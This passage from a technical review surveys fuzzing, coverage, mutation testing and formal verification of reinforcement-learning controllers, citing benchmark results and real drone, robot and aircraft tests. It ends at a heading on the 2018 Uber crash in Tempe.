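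All three methods tied on the moon-landing game, where the policy fails from about 0.5% of starts. Mazouni and colleagues tested four million evenly spaced starts in that game and found that the failures clustered in certain regions. Neither fuzzer exploited this clustering, although a search that learns from earlier tests should have been able to.

Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the number of bell curves and the update speed of the mixtures, and none gave the coverage rule a clear advantage. The exact threshold mattered little because most densities came out close to either zero or infinity, as expected from the arithmetic above.

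A likely reason for the result is that falling reward is a better sign of nearby failures than unfamiliarity is. If a mutation makes the pole swing out to 11°, the next one may well make it fall. A start that takes the cart to a new but harmless part of the track gives no such sign, and if the fuzzer keeps such starts, it has fewer of its limited tests left for more promising ones. However, the finding covers only one measure of unfamiliarity, and Mazouni and colleagues call for more research before anyone extends it to coverage guidance in general.

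### CureFuzz

The best results for novelty-guided testing come from *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its tool, CureFuzz, measures novelty with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second trains on each visited state to reproduce the first one's output. The second network's error tends to be higher in unfamiliar regions, where it has had little training, so CureFuzz uses the average error over an episode as its measure of novelty. It favours starting states with high novelty, low reward or high sensitivity.

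He et al. also measured how much of the state space each tool covered, by dividing every variable into 5, 10 or 100 bins. They compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which trains a generative network to produce new test inputs. The table shows results for three of their five controllers.

| Controller | Tool | Coverage, 5 bins | Coverage, 10 bins | Crashes in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
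| CARLA, reinforcement learning | MDPFuzz | 7.3% | 1.3% | 120 |
| | G-Model | 5.0% | 1.6% | 158 |
| | CureFuzz | 8.0% | 3.4% | 295 |
| ACAS Xu | MDPFuzz | 5.3% | 0.48% | 183 |
| | G-Model | 6.7% | 0.72% | 138 |
| | CureFuzz | 11% | 1.2% | 268 |
| Coop Navi | MDPFuzz | 0.034% | 0.00003% | 52 |
| | G-Model | 0.021% | 0.000006% | 185 |
| | CureFuzz | 0.059% | 0.00007% | 85 |

Evidence is mixed on whether tools with higher coverage find more crashes. CureFuzz had the highest coverage in all three cases and the most crashes in two. In the third, Coop Navi, G-Model found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz with about a third of its coverage on the coarser grid, because G-Model concentrated on starts near the edge of the permitted area. On four of the five controllers, whichever of MDPFuzz and G-Model had lower coverage at the coarsest setting found more crashes.

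In Coop Navi the coverage score may be little more than a count of tests. The task has 12 starting numbers, so if the grid uses all of them, 10 bins give 10¹² cells and 100 bins give 10²⁴. CureFuzz's scores then correspond to roughly 700,000 occupied cells on the first grid and a million on the second. The number of occupied cells barely rose while the total grew a trillionfold, as would happen if most tests already occupied separate cells. On such a grid, a faster tool would score higher regardless of which states it tested. CureFuzz's analysis takes 0.006 seconds per test in Coop Navi, compared with 0.033 for MDPFuzz.

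Removing CureFuzz's novelty measure tests more directly whether novelty helps. Without it, the crashes CureFuzz found fell from 295 to 46 on the CARLA controller in the table and from 268 to 46 on ACAS Xu, and its coverage on the finest grid fell by more than half. This is evidence that novelty can help a fuzzer, but the result may not transfer to other fuzzers, because CureFuzz without the measure was unusually weak and found far fewer crashes than MDPFuzz on both controllers. He and colleagues also took their MDPFuzz from the original package, in which Mazouni and colleagues found the bugs.

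### Six methods on equal terms

A larger comparison, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026), gave six methods 12 hours on each task and repeated every run five times. It counted a crash only if a separately trained, more reliable policy could complete the same test, which excludes tests that no policy could pass.

Besides random testing and the three tools above, the study included SeqDivFuzz and QDFuzz. SeqDivFuzz uses a neural network to compare each running episode with earlier ones, and stops the episode early if its states look too similar to theirs. The study describes SeqDivFuzz as guided by state coverage. QDFuzz searches for the worst result within each of many types of behaviour.

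| Method | BipedalWalker tests | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests | CARLA tests | Crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.6 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 | 1,909 | 291 | 15.2 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2,217 | 140 | 6.3 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 7.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 | 2,067 | 77 | 3.8 |
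| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 | 2,175 | 195 | 9.0 |

SeqDivFuzz found 97 crashes on BipedalWalker, and random testing found 83 times as many. Most of that difference comes from speed, since random testing ran 60 times as many episodes and each was only about 1.4 times as likely to end in a crash. Speed cannot explain the result on CARLA, where SeqDivFuzz found half as many crashes as random testing even though the slow simulator limited every method to about 2,000 tests. The exact ratio is uncertain because the CARLA results for SeqDivFuzz, like those for MDPFuzz and QDFuzz, varied a lot between runs.

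CureFuzz also did worse than random testing on both tasks, in contrast to its original evaluation. On BipedalWalker it found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run from an initial pool of 1,000 starts, which suggests that it dropped each start after one crash. The study reports that CureFuzz discarded so many starts that it ran out before the 12 hours were over. Its low count may therefore be due more to how it manages its pool than to any fault in its novelty measure.

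MDPFuzz found the most crashes on both tasks, but this is probably not evidence for coverage guidance, because the version tested was most likely a search for low reward that ignores coverage. The study says that it used an updated version because the replication had found simpler methods to be better, and elsewhere it describes the tool as driven by sensitivity. It never states that the density calculation was removed, but the number of tests also suggests this. MDPFuzz ran only 19% fewer BipedalWalker tests than random testing, whereas Mazouni and colleagues found that computing coverage more than doubled the running time on that task.

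### Many failures or many kinds

Crash counts can exaggerate how much a tester has learned. The 2026 study counts two crashes as different if either the starting conditions or the path differ at all, so thousands of them can come from one weakness. Its cluster counts, one for starting conditions and one for movements, better show how varied the crashes were. In one BipedalWalker cluster the robot toppled forwards at low speed, and in another it fell over backwards, which look like separate problems.

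| Method | BipedalWalker, kinds of start | Kinds of movement | CARLA, kinds of start | Kinds of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Coverage guidance looks better here, because SeqDivFuzz's crashes, though far fewer than random testing's, came from more varied conditions on both tasks. But its 97 crashes on BipedalWalker fell into only two kinds of movement, compared with about 16 for random testing. On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they fell into the fewest kinds of movement. The clustering is fairly crude. The score that sets the number of clusters needs at least two, so a count of 2.0 may simply mean that the clustering found no clear groups.

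Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should look for varied failures, not just as many as possible, and suggest treating the variety of behaviour in tests as a form of coverage. Their method, the basis of QDFuzz, describes each episode by two hand-chosen measures and divides their values into a grid. For the moon-landing game, the measures are the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. One version, MAP-Elites, keeps the start that led to the lowest reward in each cell and mutates these starts. Another, Novelty Search, ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour.

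With 5,000 tests each, MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three tasks, by 12% in the taxi game, 30% on BipedalWalker and up to 206% in the moon-landing game. Novelty Search was less reliable, finding 56% more failures than random testing on BipedalWalker but 23% fewer in the taxi game. Its BipedalWalker result varied from 90% more to about 20% fewer, depending on which two numbers described the behaviour. So a form of coverage can help a search that is also guided by low reward, if the coverage uses variables relevant to the task. A search guided by novelty alone can do worse than random testing if the variables are poorly chosen.

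Even then, failures that are more varied by one measure can be less varied by another. In the moon-landing game, both versions filled more than twice as many cells with failures as random testing did, but the final states of those episodes were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft was touching down in many different places and then hitting the same edge of the landscape.

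Varied failures should be more useful for repairing a policy, and the 2026 study offers some support for this. It retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes from each method, then tested each retrained policy with all six methods. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's 85 crashes produced a policy in which every method found fewer crashes than before. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes cut the number QDFuzz could find by 41.5%, but random testing then found 15% more. The KataGo experiments showed the same problem, as a fix for known failures left similar ones in place.

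However, the study doesn't show that retraining on either numerous or varied crashes made the policy safer in ordinary conditions. On 1,000 random starts set aside in advance, the policy failed 1.6% of the time both before retraining and after retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes, compared with 1.3% after retraining on MDPFuzz's and 1.9% after retraining on QDFuzz's. Differences of three failures in 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

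The test results needed for assurance depend on the decision. One serious failure may be enough to stop a release. Engineers who want to fix the controller need examples of the different kinds of failure, since many repeats of the same fall add little to the first few. Estimating risk requires weighting each kind by how often it will occur in service, which neither a crash count nor a cluster count does. The same BipedalWalker policy crashed in 1.0% to 5.6% of tests depending on the method, so a directed search's crash rate reflects the search more than the policy.

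Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, build a set of varied, difficult tests meant for any policy trained on the same task. They run each candidate test on several policies and score it by the fraction that fail. With five policies, a test that four fail scores 0.8. A test that all of them fail scores zero, because there is no evidence that it can be passed. They then divide behaviours into a grid and keep the hardest test in each cell. A filled cell is more informative than a visited cell in an ordinary coverage map, because it shows that the tests include the hardest known challenge of that kind. An empty cell is still ambiguous, because the behaviour may be impossible or the search may have missed it.

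### Searching where failure is likely

A directed search can find failures without any coverage measure, and its findings can be used to estimate a failure rate. Uesato and colleagues showed this in 2018 with their simulated humanoid, which had to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Because falls were so rare, training a network to predict them directly would have required far too many episodes. They instead used the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy, recorded during training. Their network took a starting pose and the stage of training as inputs and predicted the chance of a fall.

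Each round of the search generated many new starting poses and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. Across five policies, the search took a median of about 33 episodes to find a fall. This took about six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. On a simulated racing task, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 1,000 to five.

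A simpler search replayed every start from which the policy had failed during training. It often beat random testing, but it never found a fall for one humanoid policy, which had learned to handle those starts and still failed from others.

A search that favors difficult starts will overestimate the failure rate unless testers correct for it. Uesato and colleagues draw starts from their normal distribution and accept each one with probability √f, where f is its predicted chance of failure. When an accepted start leads to a failure, they count it as Z/√f failures, where Z is the average of √f over normal starts.

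Suppose 1% of starts are difficult, with f = 0.25, and the rest are easy, with f = 0.0001. The search accepts half of the difficult starts and one in 100 of the easy ones, so difficult starts make up a third of the tests instead of 1%. Z is about 0.015, so each failure from a difficult start counts as 0.03 and each failure from an easy one as 1.5. On average the weighted total gives the true failure rate, even if the predictions are wrong, as long as f is above zero wherever the policy can fail.

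For the humanoid, this method took 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The correction can fail if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous region as very safe, because the tests will then seldom go there and a limited campaign will probably report too low a risk. A coverage map could help by showing which regions the tests had neglected because of the predictor's ratings. The method also assumes that the final policy fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures.

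Later work has applied similar ideas to driving. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Lu and others that trains a second agent to change the weather, pedestrians and other vehicles during a test so that the car makes dangerous decisions. This search finds failures but does not by itself give a failure rate. In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments, then weighted the crashes by how likely that behaviour would be on real roads. They estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model of driver behaviour matches real drivers.

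### Coverage and faults in other software

Researchers have studied this question for longer in conventional software, where coverage usually means the share of lines or branches that tests have run. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and compared each set's coverage with its ability to detect faults. Among sets with the same number of tests, the correlation was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict fault detection any better.

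The comparison at equal size matters because a larger set of tests tends to cover more and find more faults, even if coverage does not help find them. Speed has the same effect in the fuzzing experiments, because a tool that runs ten times as many episodes will usually visit more cells and record more crashes. The replication of MDPFuzz removed this effect by giving every method 5,000 tests, and the advantage of coverage guidance disappeared.

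Neural networks show a similar pattern. A review by He and colleagues describes several studies that cast doubt on neuron coverage as a guide for testing controllers, including the mountain car experiment, where it had no positive correlation with reward. The review also cites a study of image classifiers by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in which a measure of variety in the test images found more faults than neuron coverage and took less time to compute. This result favours testing with varied inputs, which is closer to state coverage than to neuron coverage. But it comes from networks that classify one image at a time, where an error counts immediately and no later action can correct it.

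Even if the correlation is weak, coverage can still show what testing missed. Tests that never run a line of code cannot detect a fault in it, and likewise tests that never put the cart on the outer track cannot show how the policy behaves there. The experiments count against the strong claim, that a high score is evidence that the tests are good. They don't count against the weak claim, which concerns only the regions that testing missed.

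### Checking the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing is a way to judge a set of tests without relying on coverage. Testers mutate the software instead of the inputs by introducing a deliberate fault, then run the tests and see whether the results change. If the tests cannot distinguish the faulty version (the mutant) from the original, they would probably miss a similar accidental fault.

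The natural place to insert a fault in a learned controller is the training process. In *µPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 posts on programming sites to collect faults that real developers had reported. These include too few training episodes, a badly chosen discount factor, missing exploration and starting states that never vary. The last two also cause poor training coverage. The team derived 15 kinds of mutation from these faults, built eight of them into a tool, and tried it on cart-pole, a parking task, a moon-landing game and a humanoid. The tool distinguished strong test generators from weak ones, and was more sensitive than an earlier tool, RLMutation.

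In cart-pole, for example, testers could train a second policy for a tenth of the usual time. If both policies pass 1,000 tests from near-vertical starts but only the properly trained one passes when the pole starts at 8°, the near-vertical tests are too easy to detect the undertraining. A coverage map would show that those tests never reached 8°, but not whether reaching 8° affects which faults they detect. Mutation testing can also reveal that a set of tests is weak even when it visits every cell, for instance if the tests stop each episode before a slow drift towards the end of the track becomes a failure.

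Mutation testing can also miss failures, because the mutants represent mistakes that somebody has thought of. Tests that detect all of them may still miss a fall that happens once in 110,000 episodes. The method also takes a lot of computation, since each mutant has to be trained from scratch. Training results vary with the random seed, so testers need several copies of both the original and the mutant before they can attribute a difference to the fault. Thomas and colleagues criticise an earlier approach for relying on a single training run, which could make an unlucky seed look like a detected fault.

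## Proofs that cover every state

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls for formal verification because testing alone cannot rule out rare failures. Formal verification proves properties of a policy mathematically instead of sampling its behaviour.

The most common approach is reachability analysis. A verifier takes a region of states and bounds every action the network could choose there. It then uses the equations of motion to bound every state that could come next, and repeats this from the new region. If none of the regions contains an unsafe state, no episode that starts in the first region can reach one within the number of steps analyzed. Engineers do not need to know how fast the safety margin can change, as they do for the grid argument, because the verifier computes its bounds from the network's weights and the equations of motion.

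### One step on cart-pole

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition for tools that verify neural controllers together with the machines they control. In their version of cart-pole, the network outputs a number u every 0.02 seconds, and the cart accelerates at 2u metres per second squared. With their values for mass, length and friction, the pole's angular acceleration at small leans is about

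30.6 × lean − 358 × u − 0.2 × angular speed,

in degrees and seconds. Suppose the pole leans between 1° and 2° to the right and is falling at between 0 and 5° per second.

The verifier first bounds u. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. If a neuron computes max(0, 2a − 3b), where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, its output must be between 0 and 4. The verifier computes intervals like this layer by layer until it has one for u, say 0.3 to 0.5.

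The lowest possible angular acceleration combines the smallest lean, the strongest push and the most friction: 30.6 − 179 − 1 = −149.4. The highest combines the opposite extremes: 61.2 − 107.4 − 0 = −46.2. Over 0.02 seconds, the pole's speed therefore falls by between 0.9 and 3.0° per second. The new speed is between −3.0 and 4.1° per second, and the new lean is between 1° and 2.1°. This is well short of 12°, so the verifier continues from the new box. (The calculation holds the pole's speed constant while it updates the lean. Tools for continuous motion add an allowance for the resulting error.)

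The new box is larger than necessary. Its lowest speed is calculated for a pole that starts at rest but has the friction of a pole falling at 5° per second. The calculation also pairs the smallest lean with the strongest push, although the network probably pushes hardest at the largest lean. In one step, the range of speeds grows from 5 to 7.1° per second, and the excess carries over into the next step.

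Overestimation can prevent a proof that a safe controller is safe, although it cannot make an unsafe one look safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that early methods often had this problem. Newer tools use shapes that represent how the variables depend on each other, or split the starting region into smaller pieces and verify each one. Splitting reduces the overestimate, but the number of pieces multiplies with each added variable, as in a grid.

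### Finitely many regions

If actuators sometimes fail at random, engineers may be unable to prove that a controller will never fail, but they can still bound the probability that it will. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds this probability for controllers with a fault that causes each action to be executed twice with probability 0.2.

The method splits each box of states until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. It then computes where a single and a double action could lead from each piece, which produces a finite model whose states are boxes. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of reaching given states in a finite model, finds the highest probability of failure within a set number of steps.

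Suppose a box has two pieces. The pole stays up after either outcome if it starts in the first piece, but a double push topples it if it starts in the second. The whole box then has a failure bound of 0.2, because the true state could be in the second piece. If the engineers split the starting box, the first piece gets a bound of zero.

Bacci and Parker tried this on networks with three layers of 64 neurons. For cart-pole, the model had about 75,000 boxes and took 30 minutes, and large parts of the starting region had failure bounds close to zero. A pendulum with only two state variables needed about 160,000 boxes, and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. Both analyses covered only seven time steps, 1.4% of a full cart-pole episode, and a bad push can easily take longer than that to bring the pole down.

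### Verification during training

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) makes the policy easier to verify by training it on cells from the start. The network receives the upper and lower limits of the current cell instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action throughout a cell. After a round of training, the program works out which cells could follow each cell, and a model checker tests the required properties. If a property fails, the program splits the cells where the failure occurred and resumes training.

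This largely meets one of the conditions for the strong claim, that good behaviour in one state must be informative about the rest of its cell. The action is the same across the cell, and the intervals limit how far the outcomes can differ.

On six control tasks, Jin and colleagues verified all 16 combinations of network and property for networks trained on cells. An existing tool, Verisig 2.0, verified only eight of the 16 for conventionally trained networks. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because Verisig could not handle the type of property in six of the other eight cases. Simulation, which gives a fairer comparison, found violations in three of the conventional cases, including cart-pole, and none for the networks trained on cells.

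Network size hardly affects this method's verification time, because the verifier only needs one action per cell. On the mountain car task, going from two layers of 16 neurons to two layers of 200 raised the time from 27 to 29 seconds, while Verisig's rose from 46 seconds to over an hour. But the number of state variables still has a large effect. Each verification took 1.2 seconds on average for a pendulum and 54 minutes for cart-pole.

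### Testing the decisions that matter

A policy's choice matters much more in some states than in others. Either push is harmless when the pole is upright and the cart is in the middle of the track, but when the pole leans 11° and is still falling, one push may save it and the other will not. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to verify a policy without querying it in every state.

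The method needs a finite model of the task with all its transition probabilities. It calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic probability of staying safe when starting from each state. For the optimistic probability, it assumes that the policy takes the safest action in every untested state, and for the pessimistic one, the most dangerous. A state's importance is the difference between the optimistic probabilities after its best and worst actions. The method queries the policy in the most important states, fixes the policy's chosen actions in the model and recalculates. Once the pessimistic probability for a state reaches the required level, the policy meets the safety requirement from that state, whatever it does in untested states.

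In a small grid with lava and slippery tiles, the agent could be in any of 49 squares and face four ways, giving 196 states. The program needed only 33 queries, or 17% test coverage, to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. Querying in random order took almost 196 queries. The coverage percentage matters less here than whether any untested decision could still change the result.

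The same experiment offers some evidence about training coverage. The policy with the unsafe states had started every training episode from the same state. A second policy, which trained from random starting states, was safe in every state where safety was possible. But the experiment compared only one policy of each kind, in a very small world.

Pranger and colleagues also verified drone policies on a model with 25,517 states and five levels of wind noise. At the three lowest levels, the policies behaved safely in every state where a safe choice existed. At the two highest, they behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 such states, although their designers had built them specifically for safety. At one noise level, the ranking cut the total time from 30 minutes to under five.

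For an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested 20% of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it assumes that the untested states in a group behave like the tested ones. The researchers acknowledge that this version can miss unsafe behaviour, so it no longer gives a proof.

Even the full version depends on a model that lists every state, which is practical only when there are few variables.

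### Models built from logged data

Engineers who have logs but no equations can build the finite model from the logged states. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) group these states into clusters and estimate how often the policy moves from one cluster to another. They then use the model checker Storm to look for paths to unsafe clusters. If Storm finds none, that doesn't prove the policy is safe, because the log may have gaps. They therefore run a further search, which starts from the logged states with the highest estimated risk and moves towards states the log represents poorly.

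The tests covered two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, and insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 episodes, the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. In insulin dosing, an existing fuzzer found the most violations, but in states much closer to the logged data.

Le and colleagues then added a shield, which switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, so model checking alone would have passed both controllers. The search still found 63 violations in one task and 57 in the other.

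The exact counts may not be fully reliable, because the published algorithm records a violation when a learned risk estimate crosses a threshold, not necessarily when a collision occurs. It also alters states in the middle of an episode, which Pang and colleagues avoided as unrealistic.

The model can also misrepresent the policy. Its action matched the policy's in 83% of clusters in Navigation2, 51% in Maze and 37% in insulin dosing. Le and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of missing a violation, but they assume that every unsafe path either appears in the model or starts in a cluster marked as high-risk. Engineers would have to know about the missing paths to check this assumption. Bacci and Parker's boxes avoid this weakness because they come from the equations and include every possible next state, visited or not.

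### Weighting proofs by how often they apply

A verifier may succeed for some starting regions and fail for others. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, turn such mixed results into a failure estimate by weighting each region by how often the robot starts there:

estimated failure rate = Σ (share of starts in region i) × (1 − probability that region i is safe).

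If 90% of starts are in regions with a proof and the verifier cannot rule out a collision from the rest, the estimate is 10%, even if the robot would succeed from most of the unproven regions.

Dong and colleagues applied this to an underwater robot that had to dock in a cage, using 500 starting states and data from a real water tank. Their estimates were more pessimistic than those from ordinary simulation, as expected, because the method counts possible collisions as failures. In the original version of their verification tool, errors built up so fast that almost every starting region looked unsafe. The improved version gave tighter bounds and ran about 19 times faster. A poor estimate can therefore result from a weak verification tool as well as from a weak controller.

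The 500 starting regions were only a sample, because verifying every region was impractical, so the overall figure is still statistical. Even if all 500 proofs had succeeded, the rule for failure-free tests would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, unless the regions together covered the whole starting space.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

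Sasaki and colleagues describe a 2026 competition with four tools and 12 tasks. No network had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Not all of the controllers came from reinforcement learning, and several had learned to imitate a conventional controller. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | Network decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
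| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 20 s | 20 | Three tools succeeded |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Two tools succeeded |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Two tools succeeded |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | 500 | One tool succeeded, on a smaller starting region |

The number of state variables isn't the only difficulty. Cart-pole has a third as many variables as the quadrotor but ten times as many decisions, and each decision adds to the overestimate. CORA, the only tool that succeeded on cart-pole, had to shrink the starting region to 40% of its width in each variable, leaving 2.6% of its volume. The quadrotor task is also easier than its 12 variables suggest, because six of them start at exactly zero. One tool split its starting region into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. Another could prove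 the result only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

A reinforcement learning controller for spacecraft docking had two layers of 256 neurons. Simulations suggested that it was safe, but no tool could prove this for the full starting region. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to a speed limit that varies with distance.

The way a network is trained can greatly affect how hard it is to verify. For the robot avoiding an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on small sets of states instead of single points. A third tool could verify only the second network.

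Verifiers can analyse much larger networks if they ignore the machine that the network controls. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for this simpler problem, with benchmarks that include large image classifiers. A typical task is to determine whether any small change to an image could alter the network's output. A proof about a controller must cover hundreds of consecutive outputs, each of which affects the next input.

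### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies to the equations the verifier used, and small changes to them can reverse the verdict. In the 2026 competition, three tools verified a pendulum controller that updated its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool assumed continuous updates, and under that assumption the same network failed to bring the pendulum into the required range in time.

Verification results can also depend on assumptions about how people behave. In one task, a system advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. From an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, the tools verified the system when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation when the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closest together.

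Sensor error may also give the network a state that differs from the true one. Dong and colleagues allow for this by verifying a box around each measured position, so the proof holds for any error that stays inside the box. Camera input is harder to verify because a verifier would need a formula for every image the camera could produce from each state, including in glare or rain.

Rounding can matter in borderline cases because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds each result. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of their competition allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. The 2026 rules prevent that contradiction, but the outcome of a case very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

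Finally, the proof covers only the declared starting region and the disturbances included in the model. Of the two risks described earlier, it removes the risk of failing inside the verified region, if the model is right, but not the risk of leaving that region. If somebody bumps the cart-pole bench, the pole can jump to a state outside every box the verifier computed, even when the episode began in the verified region. Engineers can add a range of possible bumps to the equations, but this makes the boxes grow faster. One of the competition's tasks, a simple car model, includes a disturbance but limits it to 0.0001 units of acceleration.

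## What failures of real robots and vehicles show about gaps

Machines in service enter states that nobody chose to test, so records of their failures could in principle show whether coverage gaps cause harm. The published records are poorly suited to this. None of the official reports discussed below includes measurements of state-space coverage. Most of the driving systems also combine learned perception and prediction with written rules and help from remote staff, rather than running a single policy learned by trial and error. Racing drones, legged robots and one test aircraft do run reinforcement learning policies, but their developers publish few details of failures.

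Three kinds of gap come up in these cases:

- *Unconsidered state.* Engineers left the condition out altogether. For cart-pole, this could be a bench that slopes.
- *New combination.* Training or testing included each element separately but never together, such as a heavy lean on the outer track.
- *State after an error.* The machine gets there only once something has gone wrong, as when the cart rebounds from the end of its track.

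### Racing drones

In June 2022, a drone called Swift raced three champion pilots on a purpose-built track in a hangar near Zurich (University of Zurich, *Drone race*). Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues had trained its policy in a simulator that they corrected with data from real flights (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Swift flew the track alone in training. It won 15 of the 25 races against human pilots.

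Four of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two Swift was slower. Swift had practised flying through the gates many times. Only the collisions with the opponent point to something missing from its training, and the human pilot may have caused some of those.

Lighting was a clearer gap. According to a summary by NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, the drone could not handle surroundings unlike those in its training, such as an overly bright room. Swift estimates its position partly from camera images, and strong light changes how the gates look. A map of the positions and speeds covered in training would not have shown this gap, because lighting was a hidden variable.

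Kaufmann and colleagues also did not train Swift to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often fly on if the drone still works. The developers knew about this gap, which is a state after an error, and could accept it because a crash in the hangar lost them only a drone and a race. Guido de Croon, who leads a rival team, listed further conditions that such a system would have to handle, including wind, changing light, less distinct gates and other drones, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*.

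*One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test of training coverage on real drones. It compares networks trained with different amounts of random variation in the simulated drone's physics. Each network flew three times, on a battery that was full for the first flight and nearly empty by the last. With no variation in training, the drone missed the gates. It performed best with 10% variation and flew more slowly with 30%. Some breadth in training was therefore necessary, although three flights per network is a small sample.

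Race results are much harder to interpret. TII's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise* reports that a drone from de Croon's team at Delft beat a leading human pilot in Abu Dhabi in 2025. De Croon told the European Space Agency (ESA) that switching from imitation to reinforcement learning had made the team's controllers significantly more efficient and robust. In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Dajani (2026) reports that a human pilot won the next final, in January 2026, after another team's drone made a mistake. The result doesn't show whether the drone was in an unfamiliar state at the time.

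### Legged robots and a test aircraft

A policy can succeed in conditions missing from its training. The best-known example is a four-legged robot that Joonho Lee and colleagues described in 2020. Its policy had trained only in simulation and only on rigid ground, yet the robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water. The policy sensed the ground through the recent motion of the robot's joints, and soft snow may have produced motion much like that of the slips in training. If so, the missing conditions were less new to the policy than they appear. But as with the simulated cheetah, nobody could have known this in advance, so the weak claim still holds.

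The legged robot in *Agile But Safe* has a second learned policy that takes over as a backup when a network predicts a collision. Because that network also learned in simulation, it may be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the main policy.

In 2023, software agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in mock dogfights against a crewed jet. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the extensive reinforcement learning used to train the company's agent for the aircraft. According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, the agents learned defensive manoeuvres before they moved on to fast passes less than half a mile from the other aircraft. Safety pilots could switch the agents off but never had to take over in 21 test flights.

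Twenty-one flights without a takeover show only that pilots would have to intervene in fewer than about 13% of flights, with 95% confidence. This bound comes from the rule for failure-free tests, which assumes the software stayed the same, but the developers changed it between flights. The flights were acceptable because a pilot could switch the agent off, and FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft always flies with a safety pilot aboard.

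When Lockheed Martin tested a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A in 2026, test pilots could again disengage the agent (The Aviationist, 2026). BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* describes billions of simulated missions with varied missile paths and environmental conditions. That count doesn't show which combinations of paths and conditions the agent practised, and the developers have reported no failures that could reveal a missing combination.

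### Uber in Tempe, 2018

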